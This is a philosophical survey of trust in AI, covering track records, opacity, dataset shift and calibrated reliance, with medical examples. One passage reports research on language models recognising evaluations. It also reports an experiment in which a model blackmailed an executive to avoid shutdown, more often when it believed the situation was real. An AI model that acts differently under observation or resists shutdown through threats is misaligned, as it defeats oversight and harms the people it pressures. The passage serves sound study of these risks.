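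Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Philosophers derived it from cases of trust between people, so its critics ask why it should hold for machines. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, answers by appealing to the purpose of trust. He draws on Jones and Thomas Simpson, who trace the concept to people's need to cope with their vulnerability to one another. Trust helps because the trusted person can respond to it. If I let a colleague see that I'm counting on her, that itself gives her a reason to come through. To the objection that we already trust animals and institutions, Al replies that they can respond to our trust, whereas narrow AI systems (those built for a limited range of tasks) cannot. He concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible.

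Al's version is stronger than an argument based only on how people use the word "trust", because it gives a reason for taking human trust as the standard. But it depends on the premise that trust has one main function, which the best-known reply to the category-mistake argument contradicts.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen argues that we trust ropes, phones and the ground under our feet. In his account, which Viehoff discusses at length, to trust something is "to put it outside the space of evaluation and deliberation". This means being disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do what we need, and to deflect questions about whether it will. A climber who checks her rope before every move relies on it, but she doesn't trust it in this sense until she stops thinking about it and looks only for the next hold.

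Nguyen thinks the basic function of trust is to let us make other people and things part of our own agency. We couldn't get much done if we had to wonder at every step whether the floor would hold. We can also feel more than ordinary disappointment when an object fails. Viehoff imagines a violinist whose bow fails during a concert. She may not feel betrayed, but she will be shocked to lose something that had become almost part of her.

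Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed a related account of trust specifically for AI. A doctor using a new diagnostic system at first keeps forming beliefs about how well it performs. Once she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about it, she has what they call "simple trust". Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from reliance, since people often rely on things without constantly monitoring them.

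Both accounts also have odd consequences for trust between people. Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Emma Gordon describes people who seem to trust someone while still checking on them, as a parent might with a teenager learning to drive.

Still, the attitude Nguyen describes matters a great deal for black-box advice, whether or not it should be called trust. A radiologist who no longer asks whether the software might be wrong has a different attitude from one who keeps the question open, even if both follow the software on every scan.

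### Choosing a concept of trust

Viehoff suggests that philosophers should ask which concept of trust it would be best to have, instead of what "trust" really means. He sets four tests that people on both sides accept. A concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate, make sense of our feelings when trust fails, and explain distrust. He finds no clear winner. Accounts based on goodwill or commitment are more informative about our dealings with people, while Nguyen's is more useful for deciding how closely to watch a machine.

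Viehoff thinks the accounts have different merits once we allow for people who confuse the two concepts. Ryan and Al fear that users who speak of trusting AI will apply assumptions to it that fit only people, and so excuse the company behind it. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites research by Malle and Ullman, which found that people who were willing to judge AI trustworthy were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also objects that restricting trust to humans would leave us unable to *distrust* a machine, and able only to decline to rely on it. He thinks the public needs a word for the angrier, more watchful attitude when large companies impose systems that few people understand.

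This last argument is weaker than it looks. Companies make commitments, so on Hawley's account people can distrust the company that sells a system and say so angrily. Viehoff admits that his conclusion depends partly on how people would use the words, which is hard to predict.

Zanotti and his co-authors also start from what the concept of trustworthiness is for. They note that accuracy falls under only one of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Software that detects skin cancer may match doctors in tests, but some programs perform significantly worse on dark skin. The programs are also opaque, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. "Reliable" doesn't cover all of this, so Zanotti and his co-authors want to reserve "trustworthy" for reliable systems that also meet ethical demands such as fairness and respect for autonomy.

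One account treats trust in humans and trust in AI as two concepts with a common core, without claiming that AI can have goodwill. Both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both matter when people are vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. If I climb an old ladder while a colleague holds it, her moral obligation not to let me fall gives me some assurance, though she might still get distracted. Ethical constraints on the design and use of an AI system are supposed to give its users a similar assurance.

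The ladder comparison is imperfect. My colleague's obligation reassures me because she knows about it and can act on it, whereas a fairness requirement has no effect unless people enforce it. The skin-cancer example is also partly about reliability, since a program that fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. But Ryan's "reliable AI" leaves out things the guidelines were meant to secure, such as human oversight and accountability, and anyone who adopts his phrase will have to demand them separately.

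### The people behind the system

Others accept that machines can't carry obligations, but argue that trust in AI involves people who can. Margit Sutrop holds that when we speak of trusting AI, we are really speaking of trusting the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) likewise hold that trust and trustworthiness belong to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, and not to the machine alone.

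Nickel's more recent account, designed for medical AI, lies between Sutrop's and Nguyen's. On this account, a doctor trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something that matters and has both predictive and normative expectations of it. Suppose a hospital uses a program to estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor predicts that the estimates will be good and believes that the program ought to do what it was built for. The normative expectation applies to the program, but its developers are obliged to meet it and deserve the blame if they don't. Durán and Pozzi object that this makes it unclear whether the doctor trusts the program or its developers, and Nickel leaves the question open.

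Sutrop's answer is clearer, but developers can't always foresee what a system that learns from data will do, so a patient may suffer from a mistake that seems to be no one's fault in particular. This doesn't seem to defeat Sutrop's answer, because developers can still owe people careful testing, honestly reported figures and quick repairs, even if they can't promise that every output will be right.

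A few philosophers instead attribute a small degree of agency to machines. Georg Starke and his colleagues borrow Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin key that can't be removed until the door is locked. They count the key as an agent in a minimal sense because it helps enforce a house rule, and they think AI systems can be agents in this sense too. But even if they are right, nobody would hold the key responsible for what it does, so minimal agency doesn't supply the part of trust that Ryan says is missing.

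### Degrees of trust, and warranted trust

Ferrario (2025) now argues, in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that trust is a measurable property of reliance, not reliance plus an extra factor. Other things being equal, people trust a system more if they monitor it less or are more confident that it will succeed.

In one hypothetical example, Bob is a lung specialist who uses AI to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. He follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but only after reading its documentation, interrupting his colleagues for second opinions and getting an engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues make equally good use of the system with far less effort, so they trust it more. Even if the hospital requires everyone to carry out certain checks, Bob's trust can still grow as he becomes more confident.

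This makes trust much easier to study in experiments. It also implies that anyone who relies on a system trusts it at least a little. A radiologist whose hospital forces her to follow software she considers useless would count as trusting it a little, though she would not say that she does.

Trust can be strong without being deserved. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust was unwarranted because it came from her false credentials. Trust is warranted when it comes from the qualities that make someone or something trustworthy. Ferrario similarly says that reliance on AI should be grounded in the system's objective capabilities, such as predictive performance, safety and robustness.

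Trust in a system is therefore warranted only if the person trusts it because it is trustworthy. A radiologist who follows accurate software because its screen looks professional will get good results, but she would have followed bad software with the same screen just as readily. Trust is also warranted only for a particular task. Evidence that the software reads scans from one machine well doesn't automatically support trusting it on scans from another.

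### Reliable but untrustworthy

Pritchard's article, published in *Synthese* in August 2026, argues that generative AI (systems that produce text or images) is not a trustworthy source of information in either sense of the word. His first argument is about trust between people, where an informant is trustworthy only if she presents what she believes to be true. He borrows a case from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution excellently because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. Generative AI, he argues, doesn't understand its own output, so it can't believe or disbelieve it. It therefore fails this condition for trustworthiness, though it isn't lying. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether it understands.

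Pritchard's second argument concerns trust in objects and doesn't depend on what machines believe. He says an object is trustworthy only if it could not *easily* fail, a property he calls safety and distinguishes from a high success rate. Few people would trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that almost stops it from opening on every jump. Pritchard thinks generative AI is similar. It usually gives accurate answers, but it can easily make things up, including sources that don't exist, because nothing in the way it works is aimed at producing true answers. Someone who believes an answer only because a chatbot gave it therefore doesn't know that it is true, even when it is.

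The parachute example shows that a success rate can leave out something important, but it is less clear that generative AI as a whole resembles the parachute. A chatbot might easily invent a reference to an obscure court case but be very unlikely to make a mistake about a common painkiller. Safety would then depend on the kind of question, and Pritchard's verdict would be too sweeping. His practical advice still holds, because users often can't tell which kind of question they have asked. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check its answers, as the man with the tablets can do using his leaflet. There is also a dispute about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain the system.

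### A thermometer, a diagnostic model and a chatbot that says it cares

The accounts classify three familiar cases differently.

| What trust adds to reliance | Thermometer | Diagnostic model | Chatbot that says it cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, or readiness to feel betrayed | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only, though users may feel otherwise |
| A commitment or obligation | Trust only in the maker | Trust only in developers and the hospital | Trust only in the company |
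| An unquestioning attitude | Trust, if the user doesn't think to doubt it | Trust, once the doctor stops questioning it | Trust, if the user stops questioning it |
| Discretion, with both kinds of expectation | Hardly trust, as it has no discretion | Trust, with obligations on the developers | Depends on what the company built it to do |

A thermometer is an easy case because it matters little whether its user "trusts" it. A parent who sees a reading of 39 degrees may go straight for the medicine either way.

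The difference between the two kinds of expectation matters in practice with the diagnostic model. Suppose a company truthfully tells a radiologist that its software misreads five scans in 100. When it misreads one, she may be disappointed, but the company has broken no commitment about accuracy. If the company had tested the software only on easy scans and kept quiet about it, she would have grounds to blame the company for the same misreading, because it would have failed to do what it ought to have done.

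The chatbot is a harder case because it can produce words that would justify trust if a person said them sincerely. A lonely user tells it about a bad day, and it writes that it cares about her. Computer scientists use the term "ELIZA effect", after an early chatbot, for cases where humanlike output misleads people into attributing thought and understanding to a program. If premise 2 of the category-mistake argument is true, a user who trusts the chatbot because she thinks it cares has made this mistake. On Pritchard's view, the chatbot hasn't lied to her, since it has no beliefs to misrepresent. But the company could have trained it not to say such things, and can be blamed. Experiments are needed to establish how far users actually credit chatbots with motives.

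She might also stop questioning its advice because it seems kind. Nguyen could say that she trusts it, while Baier's followers could say that she only seems to. Both could add that the kind words are no evidence that its advice is right, so any trust they produce is unwarranted.

None of this rules out trust in some future machine. Zanotti and his co-authors discuss only current systems, which they assume have no motives or moral obligations. Pritchard likewise leaves open whether later kinds of AI could be trustworthy. If a machine had beliefs and goodwill, premise 2 would be false, and the category-mistake argument would not apply to that machine.

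### What the dispute changes in practice

What researchers measure depends on which account of trust they use. An experimenter who follows Ferrario can count how often people check a system's advice. One who follows Hawley has to ask people whether they think anyone owes them good advice, and whom they would blame for bad advice. Two studies of "trust in AI" may therefore report different results without contradicting each other. Ferrario notes that reviews of the experimental work have found no consistent body of evidence on trust in AI, and part of the reason is probably that studies define trust differently.

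Whether trust goes to a system or to the people behind it also affects how people complain. If it always goes to the people, a patient who feels betrayed by a diagnosis should ask what the hospital and the developers promised. This advice is useful on any of the accounts, because even Nguyen, who argues that people can trust objects such as ropes, doesn't expect an object to apologise. For regulators, the choice between "trustworthy" and "reliable" matters less than the specific requirements. A law that required reliable, fair and accountable AI under human oversight would protect people just as well without the word "trust".

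When the software gives an 80 percent probability of cancer, whether the radiologist should order a biopsy depends on how good the software is on scans like this one and on the harm each kind of mistake would do. The dispute doesn't settle either of these. Ryan and Nguyen could disagree about whether her use of the software counts as trust and still agree that she should check it more carefully after the hospital buys a new scanner.

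## Whether a track record can justify trust in an opaque system

A radiologist who can't follow how the software reached its estimate may still be able to look up how often it has been right before. People rely on many things on their track record alone. The argument that they may do the same with AI is inductive, meaning it reasons from past cases to a new one.

1. The system has been right at a known rate on past cases.
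2. The new case is like those past cases in the ways that matter.
3. If both are true, a person is justified in relying on the system as far as that rate supports, without knowing why it is right.

If the argument works, opacity alone is no reason to withhold trust, and von Eschenbach is wrong to make transparency a condition of it.

### The case for relying on a record

The most detailed theory behind the argument, *computational reliabilism*, was first developed for computer simulations. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Their theory doesn't require people to survey every step of the computation, which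 would rule out believing almost any large simulation.

Goldman illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck. To distinguish a reliable simulation from a lucky one, Durán and Formanek look for four kinds of support: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, agreement between differently built models, a history of techniques that worked or failed, and the judgment of experts. In one of their examples, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when cases would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5–10% higher. The agreement is some reason to believe that the predicted timing didn't just result from how either model was built.

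Goldman did not require people to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask researchers for reasons to think that each of their checks is sound. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity to be right. The theory therefore requires more than the inductive argument does, because a track record alone gives only part of the support Durán wants.

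Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, puts more weight on the track record. He accepts that some kinds of trust may require an explanation, but he thinks the kinds appropriate for AI do not. In the Philosopher's Zone episode *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he points out that people can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without knowing how it works, by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have. He also imagines someone finding an alien device in a field that recommends recipes. In his view, if the recipes keep suiting her tastes, she may rely on the device even if no one could explain it in principle. Baron thinks an explanation would help people rely on a system but isn't necessary.

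Doctors have long relied on treatments that work for reasons they don't understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes his view that anyone who wants people to trust a system must care about its accuracy "relative to viable alternatives". Mitchell (2025) similarly compares opaque systems to expert intuition. An experienced nurse may sense that a child is seriously ill without being able to say why, and her colleagues listen because she has been right before.

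These comparisons support the argument, but they also show that a track record must come from sound tests and cover the relevant cases. Regulators usually approve a new drug only after trials in which some patients get it and others don't, while an AI system's record often comes only from comparing its outputs with old files. Aspirin is also an awkward example because its good record in adults did not carry over to children with viral infections. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before researchers, around 1980, linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Nobody could have seen this risk from the adult figures.

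Some defenders of relying on a track record add that an explanation may not be available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through a network of things people know. In this model, an explanation can fail even if the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and wants to help, and explainers who know more may find it harder to explain. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from data, so demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may set an unusually high standard. Both points weaken the demand for an explanation, but they don't show that any particular track record is good enough.

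### How much a clean record proves

The radiologist's software could read 300 scans without a mistake and still have a true error rate of 1%. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect run of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Statisticians turn this into a rule of thumb. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the error rate *p* that would make a run of *n* cases without an error only 5% likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*. Under this *rule of three*, the true error rate after *n* cases without an error could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, the limit is 1%. A company needs 3,000 error-free cases to support a claim of one error in 1,000, and 300,000 to support the 99.999% accuracy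 that the DBTA panel thought people expect of machines.

A track record that contains errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. A system that got 15 of 300 scans wrong has an observed error rate of 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%.

The uncertainty is much greater for the cases that matter most, because they are often rare. If only ten of the 300 scans showed cancer and the software found all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of cancers. (The exact limit is 26%; the rule of three, which is rough for such small numbers, would give 30%.) The 290 healthy scans provide no evidence of how often it misses tumours. An overall error rate also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were missed cancers.

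Because of these difficulties, a company should state the number of cases, the number of each kind of error and the range of rates compatible with those numbers. The range becomes narrow with enough cases, so the difficulties don't refute the premise that the rate is known.

Deciding what counts as a correct prediction is a harder problem. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photos to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. They reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This shows that the original network had picked up some real pattern in the photos. But "criminal" here meant that someone was wanted by the police or had a conviction, which depends on the work of police and courts as well as on what the person did. Durán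 says Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, however accurately the network sorted the photos.

Baron could accept this verdict on the actual network, since its record covered only one small collection of photos. Durán doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set. If it did, the two would seem to disagree, because Durán would still want some scientific support for a link between faces and crime, while a person who relies only on the record would have to start believing the network. Most people would side with Durán, partly because the labels are suspect and partly because we already have good reason to doubt that such a link exists. We have to weigh a record against everything else we know, and require a better record when the claim is surprising.

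### The Epic sepsis model

Even a large track record can mislead a hospital if it comes from somewhere else. Epic, a US company whose software many hospitals use for patient records, developed a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company had reported that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient who developed it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

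*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It scored 63% on the same measure. At the alert threshold the hospitals had chosen, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

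Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to local patients, as hospitals should. But this implies that a hospital that hadn't tuned the model couldn't use Epic's own figures to predict how well it would work there. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later Michigan study of about 77,000 hospital stays, found a problem that more data of the same kind would not have revealed. The model scored 87% on predictions from the whole stay, 62% on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The likely reason for the drop is that the model picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis,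 such as the tests they ordered.

So the first premise can be false even when every figure in a record is correct. The rate has to describe how well the system performs at the time someone needs its advice, and preferably it should be measured by people who don't sell the system.

### When the new case is not like the old ones

The best-known warning about the second premise comes from a US project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that a neural network was the most accurate, scoring 86% on the measure used above for sepsis, against 77% for a simpler statistical model. But another model trained on the same data, which produced rules that people could read, contained a rule that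 asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that scored them as low risk was therefore accurate, and a thousand more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its predictions. But if hospitals had relied on its scores and sent these patients home, they would have removed the care that made the predictions accurate. The researchers decided against using a neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody had noticed.

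This is a strong case for wanting to see inside a system, because doctors caught the mistake by reading a rule. A defender of the inductive argument can answer that they could have caught it from the outputs alone, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the scores. They could have, but someone would first have to think of asthma. A better answer is that the argument's premise requires the new cases to be like the old ones. Patients whom hospitals treat on the model's advice are not like patients whom doctors treated without it, so the right test would compare outcomes with and without the model. Such a trial might also have been dangerous for the patients with asthma.

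The case raises a general worry about what makes one case "like" another. Two scans may look alike to a radiologist but differ in some way that matters to the software. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that a change in lighting or orientation, or a little added noise, can make a machine-learning model misclassify an image badly. If people don't know which features the system uses, they can't easily tell whether a new case resembles the old ones in those features. So the argument seems to need some knowledge of how the system works, which it was supposed to do without.

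Random sampling avoids much of this problem. If a hospital tests the software on scans drawn at random from the same stream of patients it will go on treating, the hospital doesn't need to know which features matter, because old and new cases will have the same mixture of them. This seems to be the best defence of the second premise, but it works only for the average case and only while the patients and the system stay the same.

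Patients change, and so does the information about them. Hatherley describes how a hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the model receives the same facts in a different format. A poor neighbourhood may become rich, and its residents may then have different illnesses. A celebrity may announce that she has a rare disease, prompting many people who would never have seen a doctor to get tested for it. Engineers call a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on *dataset shift*. It can occur between places as well as over time. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, accept that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a leading cancer centre in New York and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

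It is also unclear which past cases to compare a patient with. Hatherley points out that a system's reliability can differ depending on whether it is measured in the whole population, in the local community, or among patients with a particular disease. A woman of 35 might prefer the figure for women under 40 to the overall one. But if only 30 of the hospital's 300 clean scans came from such women, the error rate for them could be almost 10%. Narrowing the group strengthens the second premise, because the past cases are more like hers, but weakens the first, because there are fewer of them.

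### Systems that change, and systems that recognise tests

Developers often deal with dataset shift by retraining a model on new data, which creates another problem for its track record. Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the details of a second patient, identical in every relevant respect, and gets a different one. She can't assume the later answer is better, since adding data can reduce a model's accuracy. Copies of the same system can also diverge if two hospitals update them separately. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system.

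A track record therefore applies only to the version of the system that was used. If a hospital never updates its software, accuracy may decline, but if it updates every month, it may never have a long record for the version it is using. The hospital can reduce this problem by running each new version on a fixed set of old cases before doctors use it. This should reveal large drops in accuracy, although the old cases will gradually become less representative of new patients.

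A large language model's record in tests may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use, because the model may be able to tell the two apart. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A language model can become able to recognize tests without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly identify which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

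Recognising a test matters for a track record only if models then behave differently. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence that they can. In its experiment, the company's model Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented firm, learned that an executive was about to shut it down, and had the means to blackmail him. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its output.

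Both results concern models that companies have since replaced, and more capable ones may be better at spotting tests. The results cast more doubt on records of good conduct than on records of accuracy. There is less reason to expect a chatbot to answer a question about painkillers differently in a test, and an ordinary scan-reading program can't recognize a test at all. For systems that can tell tests from actual use, testers can make the tests more realistic or collect the record from actual use, where errors affect real users.

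### Whether a good record is enough

Even when the rate is known and the new case is like the old ones, some philosophers deny that a person should trust the system. Ning Fan, replying to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), argues that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson answers in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan holds.

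Baron says that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. A critic could object that opacity prevents people from ever having such a basis. The pneumonia model shows that it sometimes does, but the objection seems too strong for a program that a hospital has tested on thousands of randomly chosen scans. A critic could also object that something is missing even when the basis is sound. If Baron's alien device recommended medicines for a sick child instead of recipes, most parents would want to know more before using it. But perhaps they would only want more evidence because more is at stake, and a device that had cured ten thousand similar children would satisfy many of them. If so, the example supports requiring a better track record, not an explanation. On this point Baron and Robertson seem to have the stronger argument. The wider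 dispute is not settled, since Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* criticises four other papers that deny the need for explanations.

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) raise a different objection, about knowledge. They consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and its prediction is correct, but they argue that he still doesn't know the prediction is correct. Systems sometimes malfunction, he can't check this output, and a great deal depends on it. From his perspective, his belief could easily have been false, so he was lucky to be right, and a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. Pritchard similarly requires that a trustworthy object could not easily fail, but Schmidt, Putora and Fijten apply the requirement to the doctor's belief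 and judge it from his perspective.

This objection may also rule out knowledge that we normally accept. Doctors rely on laboratory results that they can't check themselves, and we normally say that they know a patient's blood sugar. A supporter of the objection could reply that somebody in the laboratory understands how the test goes wrong and would notice a faulty batch, whereas perhaps nobody would notice an opaque system's errors. The objection would then depend on how well people monitor the system, and they can improve their monitoring without explaining how the system works.

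Even if the doctor lacks knowledge, he may be justified in relying on the system. Many philosophers think that someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million doesn't know she will lose, but she would still be foolish to spend the prize in advance. The inductive argument is about whether reliance is justified, so it can hold even if the doctor lacks knowledge. If he does, he shouldn't tell his patient that the cancer won't come back, but he can tell her that the system puts her risk low and how often it has been right about women like her.

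Durán and Jongsma accept that doctors can be justified in believing a reliable system's results, but deny that this justifies acting on them. Suppose a system detects a higher risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and many of these babies will never fall ill. Both groups can accept the same prediction and still disagree about how to weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of treating too late. A record of accurate predictions can't settle that disagreement. For the same reason, a system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive may be perfectly accurate and still give the wrong advice to someone who cares more about avoiding pain.

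Durán and Jongsma are also sceptical about replacing the record with an explanation. Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that shows which features seem to drive the output. Durán and Jongsma object that users then need a reason to believe that the second model describes the first one correctly, and a heat map doesn't give them one. This is a fair objection to taking explanations at face value, but developers can test an explanation, for example by changing a feature that it marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

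The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on people who can take responsibility for the methods they use, and that nobody can do so for a system whose workings nobody knows. Peters objects that she overlooks how opaque humans are too. Durán and Jongsma likewise note that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. A track record seems to be enough for someone to take responsibility for *using* a system, provided they have looked at the record and can stop using the system when it gets worse.

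### Which uses the argument covers

Weather forecasting is close to ideal for the inductive argument. A program that predicts whether it will rain tomorrow makes thousands of predictions a year, everybody can see whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. If the program has been right nine times out of ten in a given region and season, people there can use it to plan a picnic without knowing anything about neural networks. They should be more careful with its forecast for a kind of storm that has never hit the region, since its record contains nothing similar.

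A track record can come fairly close to justifying trust in software that reads medical scans. The task is narrow and there are many cases, but finding out whether a reading was right takes effort. Hospitals perform biopsies mainly on patients whose scans look suspicious, so a tumour that both the radiologist and the software missed may go undiscovered for years. A hospital can reasonably rely on its test results, within the margin of error set by the number of cases, if it follows up patients with clear scans, tests the software on its own machines and repeats the test after each update.

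A complete track record is harder to build for loans, because a bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether those it refused would have. If its system wrongly rejects good applicants, those mistakes don't appear in the record. The bank could check for them by lending to a random few of the people it would normally refuse, though it would probably lose money on some of them. Even with a complete record, the bank would still have the duties to applicants that Grant and his co-authors describe, such as setting aside facts it ought not to use.

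The argument gives the least support for trusting a chatbot that answers whatever people ask. Its developer may publish a high score on medical exam questions, but an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it. The man with the blood-pressure tablets may leave out his kidney disease because he doesn't know it matters. He probably has no error rate for questions as people like him ask them, and he can't tell whether his own question is easy. A published test of the same version of the chatbot on real patients' questions would give him a basis for relying on it. Without one, he has only his impression of its earlier answers, most of which he never checked.

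## What makes reliance appropriate

Suppose a hospital has properly tested its software and found that it reads 80 of every 100 scans correctly. The radiologist knows its average accuracy, but she still has to decide whether to follow it on the scan in front of her. A natural answer is that she should trust it as much as its record justifies.

### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on why people so often fail to rely on automated systems appropriately, and argued that people's trust should match what a system can do. Such trust is called *calibrated*. *The More You Know* (2019), a study of automated driving, traces the idea to work by Muir in 1987. Lee and See distinguish *misuse*, which is relying on a machine in ways that violate critical assumptions about it, from *disuse*, which is rejecting abilities it has. These terms are close to over-reliance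 and under-reliance.

Researchers can measure reliance by asking people how much they rely on a system or by observing how often they follow its advice, but the two measures agree only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425). The measures below are based on people's decisions rather than their ratings.

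Even when reliance matches the software's average accuracy, it matters which readings the radiologist follows. Suppose she only has to say whether each scan shows cancer, so rejecting a wrong reading gives her the right answer. The software is right on 80 scans out of 100, and she follows it on 80. If those are the 80 scans it read correctly, she gets all 100 right. If she picks the 80 at random, she will on average follow 64 correct readings and reject 4 wrong ones, which gives her 68 right answers. If she follows all 20 wrong readings and rejects 20 correct ones, she gets only 60 right. In the last two cases, she would have done better by following the software on every scan, which would have given her 80.

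Whether a radiologist can tell good AI advice from bad depends on the kind of mistakes the software makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If the errors are all random, her best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the software or her own judgment. In that case, if she knows that the software is right on four scans in five, and she is right on fewer alone, she should follow it on every scan. She can do better by choosing case by case only if the errors have a pattern, for example if the software is less accurate on images from a new scanner.

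### Eight ways a decision can go

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 published experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their decision. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis use these combinations to compare three views of what counts as appropriate reliance.

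| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
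| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

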